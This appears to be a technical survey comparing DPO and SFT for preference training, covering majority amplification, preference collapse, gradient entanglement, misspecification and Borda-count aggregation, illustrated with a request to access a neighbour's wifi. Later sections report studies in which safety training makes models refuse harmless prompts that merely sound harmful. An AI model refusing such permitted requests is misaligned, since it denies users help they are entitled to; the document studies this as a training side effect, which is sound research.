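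where $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". The model that minimises the SFT loss is simply $\pi_w$. So a response becomes more likely under SFT if annotators often chose it, and more likely under DPO if they chose it more often than they rejected it, compared with the other responses. The two formulas agree when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, because $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ then cancel.

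Applied to the wifi prompt, however, the theorem gives a different exponent from the one derived above. Complying is the chosen response in a share $p$ of the pairs and the rejected one in a share $1-p$, so its ratio is $p/(1-p)$. For refusing the ratio is $(1-p)/p$. Dividing one by the other gives $(p/(1-p))^2$, and the odds of complying become

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2/\beta}.$$

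The difference arises because Pan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are drawn independently from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. In the wifi data the two are strongly dependent, because whenever the chosen response complies, the rejected one must refuse.

Independent draws would produce four kinds of pair. Complying beats refusing with probability $p \times p$, and refusing beats complying with probability $(1-p) \times (1-p)$. The other two kinds contain the same response twice, so their implicit rewards are equal, and they add a constant $\log 2$ to the loss without affecting training. In the pairs that do affect training, the odds of complying beating refusing are $p^2$ to $(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.6$ the odds are 0.36 to 0.16, a 69% majority instead of 60%. The original derivation applies to this stronger majority, and squaring the odds has the same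 effect as halving $\beta$. With a 55% majority, a reference model equally likely to comply or refuse, and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem's formula gives 98% compliance, compared with 88% for the actual pairs.

For ordinary data, then, the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Its proof does not require the Bradley-Terry model to hold, as Pan and colleagues stress, but the assumption that the chosen and rejected responses are independent has much the same effect. Under that assumption, the probability that one response beats another always depends on the difference between their scores, where a response's score is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry pattern, which data from annotators with conflicting standards need not follow.

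### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues studied the same problem in RLHF and called its extreme form, in which the trained model practically ignores the minority, "preference collapse". They show that the bias remains even with a perfect reward model, whereas earlier work had attributed it to poor reward models or to the use of a single reward model for people who want different things. Their analysis also applies to DPO because RLHF and DPO have the same optimal model when the reward model fits the labels exactly.

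One cause is the small $\beta$. They calculate that at $\beta = 0.1$, a response that more than 70% of people prefer ends up with over 99% of the probability. By the formula above, a majority of about 61% is enough if the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

The other cause is the reference model, which distorts the result even at $\beta = 1$. Xiao and colleagues had two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, each write two responses to every prompt, then compared the probabilities each model gave its own pair. Very often one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more evenly spread. The researchers aren't sure why, but suspect length, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

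That makes the 50/50 reference in the table look unrealistic, at least for two particular pieces of text. Two responses with log-probabilities of −50 and −60 differ in probability by a factor of about 22,000. A 60% majority at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by only 58, so if the less likely response won 60% of its comparisons, it would still be far less likely than the other. The 50/50 reference is more reasonable if "complying" covers all the ways to comply and "refusing" covers all the ways to refuse. But DPO only compares particular texts, and the formula doesn't cover how far the effect generalises to other wordings.

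As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model with a bonus for varied responses. In theory, this makes the model match the reward model's preferences exactly. But applying the bonus to all responses ruined the smaller model's writing, so they restricted it to responses to which the reference model gives a reasonable probability. For Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, the mismatch with the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match. The trained model's responses were also more than twice as long as those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues left a DPO version to future work.

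They also raise an objection to their own argument about $\beta$. A reward model's scores may be too close together or too far apart. Dividing them by $\beta$ could correct the scale, in which case a small $\beta$ would do little harm. They take this view in their experiments, where they divide the scores by $\beta$ before comparing the trained model with them. The results are therefore evidence about the distortion from the reference model, but not about whether a small $\beta$ exaggerates majorities.

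### With one label per prompt, there is no split to copy

This analysis assumes many labels for the same two responses, which preference datasets rarely have. If each pair has a single label, the observed $p$ is either 0 or 1, however divided people are. The DPO loss on such a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows and never reaches a minimum. When $p = 1$, the odds $p/(1-p)$ are infinite, and raising them to the power $1/\beta$ leaves them infinite for every $\beta$. So $\beta$, which should keep the model close to its reference, no longer affects where training would end.

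Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified this weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. In their example, people prefer one response 80% of the time, but a small sample of labels happens to be unanimous, as would happen about half the time with three labels. The model that best fits that sample never gives the other response. They confirmed the problem in a toy experiment with three possible responses and one label for each pair. The DPO-trained model ended up always giving the winner, at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

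RLHF has the same flaw in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that the separate reward model protects it in practice. Fitting unanimous labels perfectly would require infinite scores, and a reward model never produces them, partly because developers deliberately restrain its training. The language model therefore learns from finite scores, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model still works. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

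Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the model a finite target. It replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ and $1/(2\beta)$, so training also penalises a gap that is too large. In the wifi example with an even reference, unanimous labels would lead to 99.3% compliance at $\beta = 0.1$ and 62% at $\beta = 1$, instead of 100%. IPO also exaggerates small majorities less than DPO does. With 60% of labels for complying and $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO model would comply 73% of the time.

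Single labels are a problem for SFT too. With only one chosen response for a prompt, the SFT loss is lowest when that response has a probability of 1. So if a model could treat every prompt separately, both methods would push probabilities to extremes, and the contrast between copying and amplifying would disappear. The contrast remains only because models generalise. A 60/40 split can exist across hundreds of similar prompts with one label each, and a model that cannot distinguish those prompts must treat them as one prompt with hundreds of labels.

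In practice, training also stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. Thakkar and colleagues used less than 4% of the set to train their models on helpful data. Zhang and Ranganath point out that stopping DPO after a single pass through the data, well before any sign of overfitting, can help. They explain that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, because probability may shift to worse responses outside the dataset.

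Stopping early particularly affects amplification, which builds up gradually. In the wifi example, we can measure the model's position by its log-odds of complying, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The slope with respect to these log-odds is $q - p$ for the SFT loss and $\beta(\sigma(m) - p)$ for the DPO loss. From an even reference, both methods start in the same direction, but DPO's slope is $\beta$ times SFT's. Common optimisers rescale their steps, which removes much of the resulting difference in speed, but at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO still has ten times as far to go. With 60% of labels for complying, the SFT loss is lowest at log-odds of 0.41 and the DPO loss at 4.05. A DPO run that ended a tenth of the way to that point would produce a model that complies 60% of the time, like the fully trained SFT model.

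An experiment by Zhang and Ranganath suggests that this gap between theory and practice is real. They relabelled a public dataset with a judge model so they could calculate the win rate each method should reach, then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8b. SFT matched its predicted win rate, as did DPO with a large $\beta$. DPO fell short with a small $\beta$, where the formula predicts the strongest amplification. The runs may have ended too early, or training may have gone wrong in some other way.

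Amplification also cannot explain the most striking result of Thakkar and colleagues. For any value of $p$, the DPO model in the wifi example complies at a rate between those it would reach if the labels were unanimous either way. If mixing helpful and harmless data had only changed how often the Instruct model complied, the mixed-data model's toxicity score should have landed between those of the two models trained for a single aim, but it fell well below both. The cause must involve how training on one prompt changes the responses to others.

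## Why would conflicting answers to similar prompts do harm?

Opposite labels on two different prompts can do harm because a language model produces every response from the same parameters. A training step on one prompt therefore also changes the responses to others, most of all to prompts the model processes similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programming question whose most prominent word, "kill", also appears in violent requests.

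### Two prompts and one set of weights

A small example shows when this sharing does harm. Let prompt A be the earlier request about a neighbour's wifi, and prompt B the one about the user's own. Suppose the model represents each prompt as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, of length 1. The inner product $k$ of the two vectors measures their similarity. It is 0 when they have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, in which case the model cannot distinguish the prompts. Suppose also that the model can only refuse or help, and that it starts with a 50% chance of each on both prompts. Training changes a single set of weights, which turns the features into log-odds. The data contain $n_A$ pairs that favour refusing on A and $n_B$ pairs that favour helping on B.

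Write $a$ for the log-odds of refusing on A and $b$ for the log-odds of helping on B. Both start at zero, and both ought to rise. If the training steps are small, SFT changes them at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = n_A\,\sigma(-a) - k\,n_B\,\sigma(-b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = n_B\,\sigma(-b) - k\,n_A\,\sigma(-a).$$

Here $\sigma(-a)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong response on A, so A's pairs have less effect as the model learns them. The term with $k$ is the effect of training on the other prompt. It has a minus sign because the two groups of labels favour opposite responses.

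At the start, both $\sigma$ terms equal one half, so $a$ changes at the rate $(n_A - k\,n_B)/2$. The model therefore moves the wrong way on A, towards helping, whenever $k\,n_B$ is greater than $n_A$. At $k = 0.5$, this happens when there are more than two B pairs for each A pair.

For DPO, $\beta\sigma(-\beta a)$ replaces $\sigma(-a)$, and $\beta\sigma(-\beta b)$ replaces $\sigma(-b)$. Both terms then start at $\beta/2$ instead of $1/2$, which changes the speed but not the direction. The condition for moving the wrong way is the same for both methods.

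*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) gives an equation of the same form for DPO. It describes how training on one pair changes another pair's margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For one-token responses, the change is proportional to the product of $\beta^2$, the training pair's current DPO weight, the inner product of the two prompts' internal representations, and a factor that depends on the labels. This factor is positive if the two pairs have the same labels, zero if they share no response, and negative if the labels are reversed.

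### The larger group pushes for longer under DPO

SFT and DPO begin to differ once the model has started to learn B. At $b = 3$, the model helps on B 95% of the time, and the SFT weight $\sigma(-b)$ has fallen from 50% to 5%, so B's pairs barely change the model any further. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO weight is still 43% at that point and only falls to 5% at $b = 30$. In general, the SFT weight becomes small when the log-odds reach a few units, and the DPO weight when they reach a few units divided by $\beta$.

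In this example the relation is exact. Substituting $\beta a$ and $\beta b$ for $a$ and $b$ turns the DPO equations into the SFT equations, apart from a difference in speed. The DPO model therefore follows the same path as the SFT model, but with all its log-odds multiplied by $1/\beta$. If the learning rates are set so that both methods take first steps of the same size, DPO also takes $1/\beta$ times as long.

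The table shows how often each model refuses on A when $k = 0.5$ and there are six B pairs for each A pair. The experiment by Thakkar and colleagues had roughly this ratio of helpful to harmless pairs, if they simply pooled their two sets.

| Point in training | SFT refuses on A | DPO refuses on A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| SFT at its lowest | 42% | 31% |
| SFT back where it started | 50% | 12% |
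| DPO at its lowest | 76% | 4% |

With enough training, both models almost always refuse on A and help on B, because at any $k$ below 1 there are weights that satisfy both groups of labels. But the DPO model first nearly always gives the wrong answer on A for a long stretch of training, and a run of limited length could easily end during that stretch.

These figures follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The gap could be wider with a starting model that already helps on B 95% of the time. B's SFT weight would then start at 5%, but its DPO weight would still start at one half, because DPO counts only the change from the reference model. Long responses would narrow the gap, because they spread over many tokens a shift that falls on a single choice in the example. Between two responses of 100 tokens each, a shift of 30 in the log-odds needs a change of only about 0.15 per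 token, which may hardly affect whether a reply opens with an apology.

The example still cannot explain why Thakkar and colleagues' mixed-data DPO model scored below both single-aim models. With only two possible responses, training on B alone would move A further in the wrong direction than training on both, because no A pairs would counteract the B pairs. Any explanation of the lower score therefore needs a third possible response.

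### Probability can leave both responses

DPO's gradient shows how probability can reach responses outside the pair. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest, and $g_l$ for the same direction in the rejected response. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is then

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\underbrace{\sigma(\beta\Delta_l - \beta\Delta_w)}_{c}\,\big(g_w - g_l\big).$$

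The factor $c$ is the weight that falls as the model learns the pair. The pushes on the two responses act on the same parameters, so each also affects the other response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that after a small step of size $\eta$ the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\text{chosen: } \eta\beta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \text{rejected: } \eta\beta c\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

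This coupling is called gradient entanglement. If $g_w$ has length 2, $g_l$ has length 3 and their inner product is 5, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and that of the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, in units of $\eta\beta c$. Both responses become less probable, but the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 3, so the DPO loss falls. If the lengths were swapped, both would become more probable. The chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.

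An SFT step on one pair changes the log-probability of that pair's chosen response by $\eta\|g_w\|^2$, which is never negative. The step can still lower the log-probability of another pair's chosen response.

Much of the harm comes from words that the correct and incorrect responses share. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, to name the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", DPO made the correct word more probable. When both responses continued with the same phrase, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less probable, and it fell further when the phrase was longer. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, but the gradients for some of the shared words were almost identical. Raising the probability of a shared word in one response and lowering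 it in the other therefore largely cancels out, and the net effect can be a decrease. The approximate formula did not fully predict this result, since its conditions implied that the longer correct responses should still have become more probable. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation is too loose in this case.

The practical effect of likelihood displacement depends on where the lost probability goes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in the small model OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. They explain that DPO moves the model along the vector it uses to represent "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much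 of what the two words share, roughly their negative meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than non-refusals, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In Gemma-2B-IT, a smaller model, it dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the data mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. DPO on a different, human-labelled set of responses to these prompts also caused no displacement.

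### Similar responses are not similar prompts

These experiments concern similar *responses* to one prompt, while Thakkar and colleagues' suggestion is about similar *prompts* with opposite labels, so even strong evidence from the experiments supports the suggestion only weakly. In Razin and colleagues' data, displacement came mainly from pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Pairs with one of each, like the wifi pairs, were less likely to cause it. If anything, these results favour data with more contrast within each pair, which is different from data whose labels all follow one standard.

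One theorem by Razin and colleagues covers several prompts, for responses of a single token. It describes how a preference pair on prompt B affects the probability of the chosen response to prompt A. If A's chosen response is B's rejected response, and the model's representations of the two prompts have a positive inner product, the pair on B pushes that probability down. Every such inner product was positive in the three models they checked, on one set of prompts. A pair that doesn't contradict A's can also push the probability down, if A's chosen response does not appear in it and the model, given prompt A, already favours the pair's chosen response over its rejected one.

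This theory suggests how a mixture could do worse than either of its parts. If training changes only the weights that turn features into scores for each response, DPO on refusals and helpful replies raises one score, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves the scores of all other responses unchanged. Suppose that a model initially refuses on A 90% of the time, helps 1% of the time, and does something else, such as rambling or insulting the user, 9% of the time. Suppose also that training on A's pairs alone would raise the refusal score by 3 and lower the helping score by 3, that training on B's pairs alone would lower the refusal score by 5 and raise the helping score by 5, and that these changes add together when the model trains on both.

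| Training data | Shift in refusal score | Refuses on A | Helps on A | Does something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| A's pairs only | +3 | 99.5% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| B's pairs only | −5 | 0.4% | 94% | 6% |
| Both | −2 | 43% | 26% | 32% |

Training on either group of pairs alone makes responses that neither refuse nor help rarer, but training on both groups together makes them more than three times as common. The two groups' effects on refusing and helping partly cancel, so neither becomes dominant. SFT would not have this effect in the same setting, because A's pairs would make refusing more likely, B's pairs would make helping more likely, and both would make all other responses less likely.

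The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the poor toxicity score of Thakkar and colleagues' mixed DPO model. It would explain that score well if many of the model's replies were neither refusals nor real answers, but we can't tell from the published averages whether they were.

### How distinguishable must two behaviours be?

Adding the two SFT rates from the wifi example gives

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = (1-k)\,\big[n_A\,\sigma(-a) + n_B\,\sigma(-b)\big].$$

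The sum $a + b$ measures how well the model separates the two prompts, so the model separates them at a speed proportional to $1-k$. With the same weights, prompts with $k = 0.9$ separate a tenth as fast as unrelated ones. Learning becomes impossible only when $k = 1$.

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) found a similar pattern in real models trained with DPO. For each persona, they took 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not, and asked the model whether it would say them. The right answer is "Yes" for one half and "No" for the other. The model's internal representations of the two halves lay far apart for "agreeableness" and closer together for "subscribes to total utilitarianism". Im and Li call this distance preference distinguishability. They proved an upper limit, proportional to this distance, on how far DPO can move the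 output weights in a given number of steps.

In Llama-2-7B, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas, whether training changed only the last layer or the whole model. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. If the representations within each half are close enough together, a further theorem guarantees a certain accuracy after a number of steps that shrinks as the distance between the halves grows. These results concern the speed of learning and do not give a minimum distance that two behaviours need before DPO can learn them.

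Im and Li derived a "priority level" for each behaviour in a training mixture. A behaviour's difference vector is the average representation of its "Yes" statements minus that of its "No" statements. When several behaviours are trained together, the first DPO step follows the average of their difference vectors and improves each behaviour in proportion to the inner product of its own vector with that average. A behaviour improves little if its vector is short, and it can get worse if its vector points against the others. Im and Li tested this with pairs of personas. The model learned the higher-priority persona clearly faster when the priority levels were far apart, and learned both at about the same rate when they were close. A developer who mixes harmlessness with helpfulness might therefore find that DPO learns one of them first because it is easier to recognise, not because it is more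 important.

In their other paper, on generalisation, Im and Li varied the number of personas in the training data from 1 to 16. With more personas, the margins grew more slowly over the same number of steps, partly because each persona gets a smaller share of the training. They also found that the representations of different personas have a large component in common and are nearly unrelated once it is removed. In terms of the wifi example, $k$ is well above zero even for statements on quite different subjects.

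Neither paper tested SFT. In the wifi example, SFT and DPO start in the same direction, so a priority effect in the first step would not by itself distinguish DPO from SFT. Im and Li also found that statements needing opposite answers were further apart after DPO on the full model than before it. The wifi example holds $k$ fixed, but this separation would lower $k$ during training and shorten the bad stretch.

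### Measuring the spillover directly

SFT on some prompts can also substantially change how a model answers others. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful test prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The refusal rates for both kinds of prompt rose together during training.

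To find out why, Lu and colleagues estimated how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the first word of the response to a second prompt, relative to a step on the second prompt itself. This measure is similar to $k$ in the wifi example. Its value between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high from the start and stayed roughly constant, so SFT did not teach the model to process them differently. However, the training data in this experiment contained no harmful-sounding prompts with helpful answers, so there were no opposing labels.

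Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examined gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat during SFT on data that included harmless prompts that sounded harmful, paired with helpful answers. For each of these prompts, they computed the gradient for the correct, helpful answer and the gradient for a refusal. The gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to the refusal gradients than to the helpful-answer gradients. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore make the model more likely to refuse the harmless ones too, even when all the labels are correct.

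They also found that the gradients from harmful prompts are similar to one another, while those from harmless prompts are more scattered. Because similar gradients add up and scattered ones partly cancel, a count of pairs, like $n_A$ and $n_B$ in the example, can understate the influence of a small but consistent group.

For DPO, the most direct measurement comes from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on one aim and then on another, and during the second stage they measured the cosine between the gradients for the two aims. The cosine is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. For helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, it was −0.004 in one order and −0.007 in the other. Across all four datasets and both orders, it stayed between −0.007 and 0.028.

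Training on one kind of data still damaged the model's performance on the other. Bhandari and colleagues measured the share of held-out pairs on which training had widened the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. An unchanged model scores 50%. After DPO on harmless data alone, the model scored 67.0% on harmless pairs but 38.1% on helpful ones. After DPO on helpful data alone, it scored 66.1% on helpful pairs and 41.1% on harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in both sets, and the researchers found no pairs with reversed labels. The damage therefore came from different prompts, as in the wifi example, and most of them were probably not even closely similar.

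Bhandari and colleagues conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of the harm, and suggest indirect causes such as a gradual drift of the parameters. But the cosine between the gradients may be a poor detector of conflict. It was close to zero both when training on one aim clearly harmed another and when it strongly helped, so a value near zero cannot rule out conflict. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings for general answer quality, training on instruction-following alone raised the honesty score from 50% to 84.3%, yet the cosine in the next stage was 0.004.

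Noise could be the reason. A gradient from a small batch mostly reflects details specific to those examples, which cancel out over many steps, while a small consistent part accumulates. If the consistent part made up a tenth of each gradient's length, a cosine of −0.7 between the consistent parts would be measured as about −0.007. The measurements also covered only the LoRA parameters, at five to eight points in each run.

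The damage also depends on the dataset as well as the aims. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a later dataset from the group behind BeaverTails, DPO on helpful pairs alone raised the score on harmless pairs to 73.5%, but further training on harmless pairs cut the helpful score from 67.3% to 57.4%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, built a training method on the premise that helpfulness and harmlessness pull the model in opposing directions, but these results suggest that the premise should be checked for each dataset.

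Lu and colleagues studied only SFT, as did Chen, Hao and colleagues, while Bhandari and colleagues studied only DPO. The studies also used different models and prompts. The prediction that B's pairs keep changing the model for longer under DPO than under SFT therefore remains untested. A fair test would train the same model with each method on the same two groups of prompts, and track refusals on the smaller group throughout training.

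## Does the choice of comparisons change the result even when the labels are sound?

In the example with two wifi prompts, some setting of the weights satisfied both groups of labels, so uneven numbers of pairs only delayed the right answers. If no such setting exists, the number of pairs in each group determines where training ends. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it cannot reproduce the preferences in the data exactly, which can happen even if every label is sound. Training then has to leave errors on some comparisons to reduce errors on others.

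### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in this situation. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single true reward. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times annotators compared responses $y$ and $y'$, $p^*$ the true probability that $y$ wins, and $p_r$ the probability that an implicit reward $r$ predicts. DPO then finds

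$$\min_{r}\;\sum_{y,\,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $r$ ranges over the implicit rewards that the model can express. Each term measures how far the prediction for one pair is from the truth. A model that can match every pair brings the whole sum to zero, whatever the counts. A model that cannot will fit the most frequently compared pairs best.

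Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising $\theta$ makes response 1 more likely and response 2, the best one, less likely.

Suppose annotators compare responses 1 and 2 five times, 2 and 3 five times, and 1 and 3 fifty times. Response 1 beats response 3 in 73% of those fifty comparisons, which is correct, and DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. The ten comparisons involving response 2 push $\theta$ down, but are too few to offset the other fifty.

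| Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Method | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
| 5, 5, 50 | SFT | 61% | 12% | 27% | 0.85 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10, 10, 10 | SFT | 24% | 44% | 32% | 1.12 |

The DPO rows are the results Gopalan and colleagues published, which correspond to $\beta = 1$. They did not study SFT, so the SFT rows are a new calculation that applies the SFT loss to the expected winners of the same comparisons. With the uneven counts, response 1 wins 37.9 times on average, response 2 8.1 times and response 3 14.0 times.

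Uneven counts therefore make both methods perform worse than no training, and SFT slightly more so. With five comparisons for each of the other two pairs, SFT favours response 1 over the best response once annotators have compared responses 1 and 3 more than about nine times, while DPO does so only after about eighteen. SFT counts only wins, and a response can collect more wins simply by being compared more often.

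The difference between DPO and SFT is larger if the model has a separate parameter for each response. DPO then reaches an average reward of 1.58 with either set of counts, because it can match every pair. SFT reaches 0.90 with the uneven counts and 1.41 with the balanced ones. When the labels follow a single score, DPO depends on the counts only if the model is too limited to match every pair, while SFT depends on them either way.

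However, a small $\beta$ makes DPO's mistakes more extreme. At $\beta = 0.1$, the one-parameter model gives the best response 99% of the time after training on balanced comparisons and 0.03% of the time after training on uneven ones. With SFT, the same change lowers this rate only from 44% to 12%.

A model with one parameter for three responses is an extreme case, and much of the general theory holds only for a large $\beta$. Gopalan and colleagues argue that real language models are misspecified too, since even billions of parameters are few compared with the number of possible prompts and responses. But DPO only has to fit the responses that annotators compared, and a large model often has many more parameters than its dataset has pairs. The choice of comparisons seems more likely to change the result with small adapters or with prompts that the model can hardly tell apart.

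The weighting applies across prompts as well as within them. If a model cannot fully satisfy both the helpful and the harmless pairs, the compromise will favour the larger group.

### Preferences that no single score can fit

A larger model does not always help. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the limits of the model from the case where no single score fits the preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that response 2 beats response 3 must equal the log-odds that 2 beats 1 plus the log-odds that 1 beats 3. The combined preferences of people with different tastes usually break this rule, even if each person follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

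Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of user:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Across both types, response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of comparisons, and response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5%. If each response had a single score that fitted both figures, response 2 would beat response 3 about 58% of the time. The actual figure is 52%, so DPO cannot fit all three figures exactly.

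DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn from the same pool as the dataset's responses. Shirali and colleagues prove this ranking holds for DPO with unlimited labels and a fully flexible model, adapting a result about reward models from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). Because the ranking applies to implicit rewards, the trained model may still rarely give a response with a high Borda count if the reference model hardly ever gives it.

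The ranking depends on the mix of alternatives in the dataset, so it can change even when people's preferences stay the same. In the example, suppose that responses 1 and 2 appear equally often. If response 3 makes up 2% of the pool, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1. If it makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 above response 2, because response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does.

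The order flips at a share of about 3.7%, but the probabilities barely move because responses 1 and 2 are almost tied to begin with. A larger change in the pool has a clearer effect. If all three responses are equally common in the pool, a DPO model with $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference gives response 1 about twice as often as response 2, although response 2 has the higher average reward.

SFT depends on the pool too. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the pool, the probability that a given response is the chosen one is twice its share of the pool times its Borda count. SFT learns to reproduce that probability, so it ranks equally common responses by Borda count, as DPO does. In this example its preference flips at the same 3.7%, but with equal shares for all three responses, SFT produces response 1 only about 3% more often than response 2. Because the probability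 also depends on the response's share, a response that makes up 4% of the pool can never get a probability above 8%, however good it is.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the pool matters with more realistic preferences, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group values each answer, then recalculated the Borda counts for different pools of alternatives. Changing the pool could alter the ranking for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the pool from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These are survey answers, not chatbot responses, and the values are estimated with a model of choice, but the effect evidently isn't limited to the example with two types.

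This effect does not occur with some preferences. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, consider responses with a clear order, in which a response's majority never shrinks when its opponent ranks lower. They prove that IPO, the alternative to DPO with a finite target, keeps this order whatever the pool. The Borda count also keeps it, and therefore so does DPO. In a test of their theory, they took sets of four rated responses and compared each pair on a quality picked at random. Of the sets they kept, 4,924 met the condition and 118 contained a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They left out sets of neither kind, so the share of sets open to the effect is unclear, but mixing criteria does not seem to produce cycles often.

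### Averages cannot be learned from anonymous labels

Shirali and colleagues think a single model for a mixed population should maximise the average reward across types. Borda count can give a different answer because it counts how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones have 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others, so DPO ranks them first.

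The lead is again small. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes each kind of summary equally often, DPO would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. The larger problem is the gap from a model trained on the average reward, which would write medium summaries only 2% of the time with the same $\beta$. DPO learns almost nothing from these labels because the strong preferences on the two sides cancel out.

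Whether strength of feeling should count for so much is debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question. Random noise does not raise this question. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise affects all responses equally, Borda count and average reward generally rank them in the same order.

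No training method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels, even with unlimited data. For example, two populations might compare the same two responses. In the first, everybody slightly prefers response A, by a reward gap of 0.41. In the second, 70% of users prefer A by 1.76 and 30% prefer B by 4.6. Both populations choose A in 60% of comparisons, so their datasets look identical, and DPO, SFT and RLHF would each learn the same thing from either one. But the average reward is higher for A in the first population and for B in the second.

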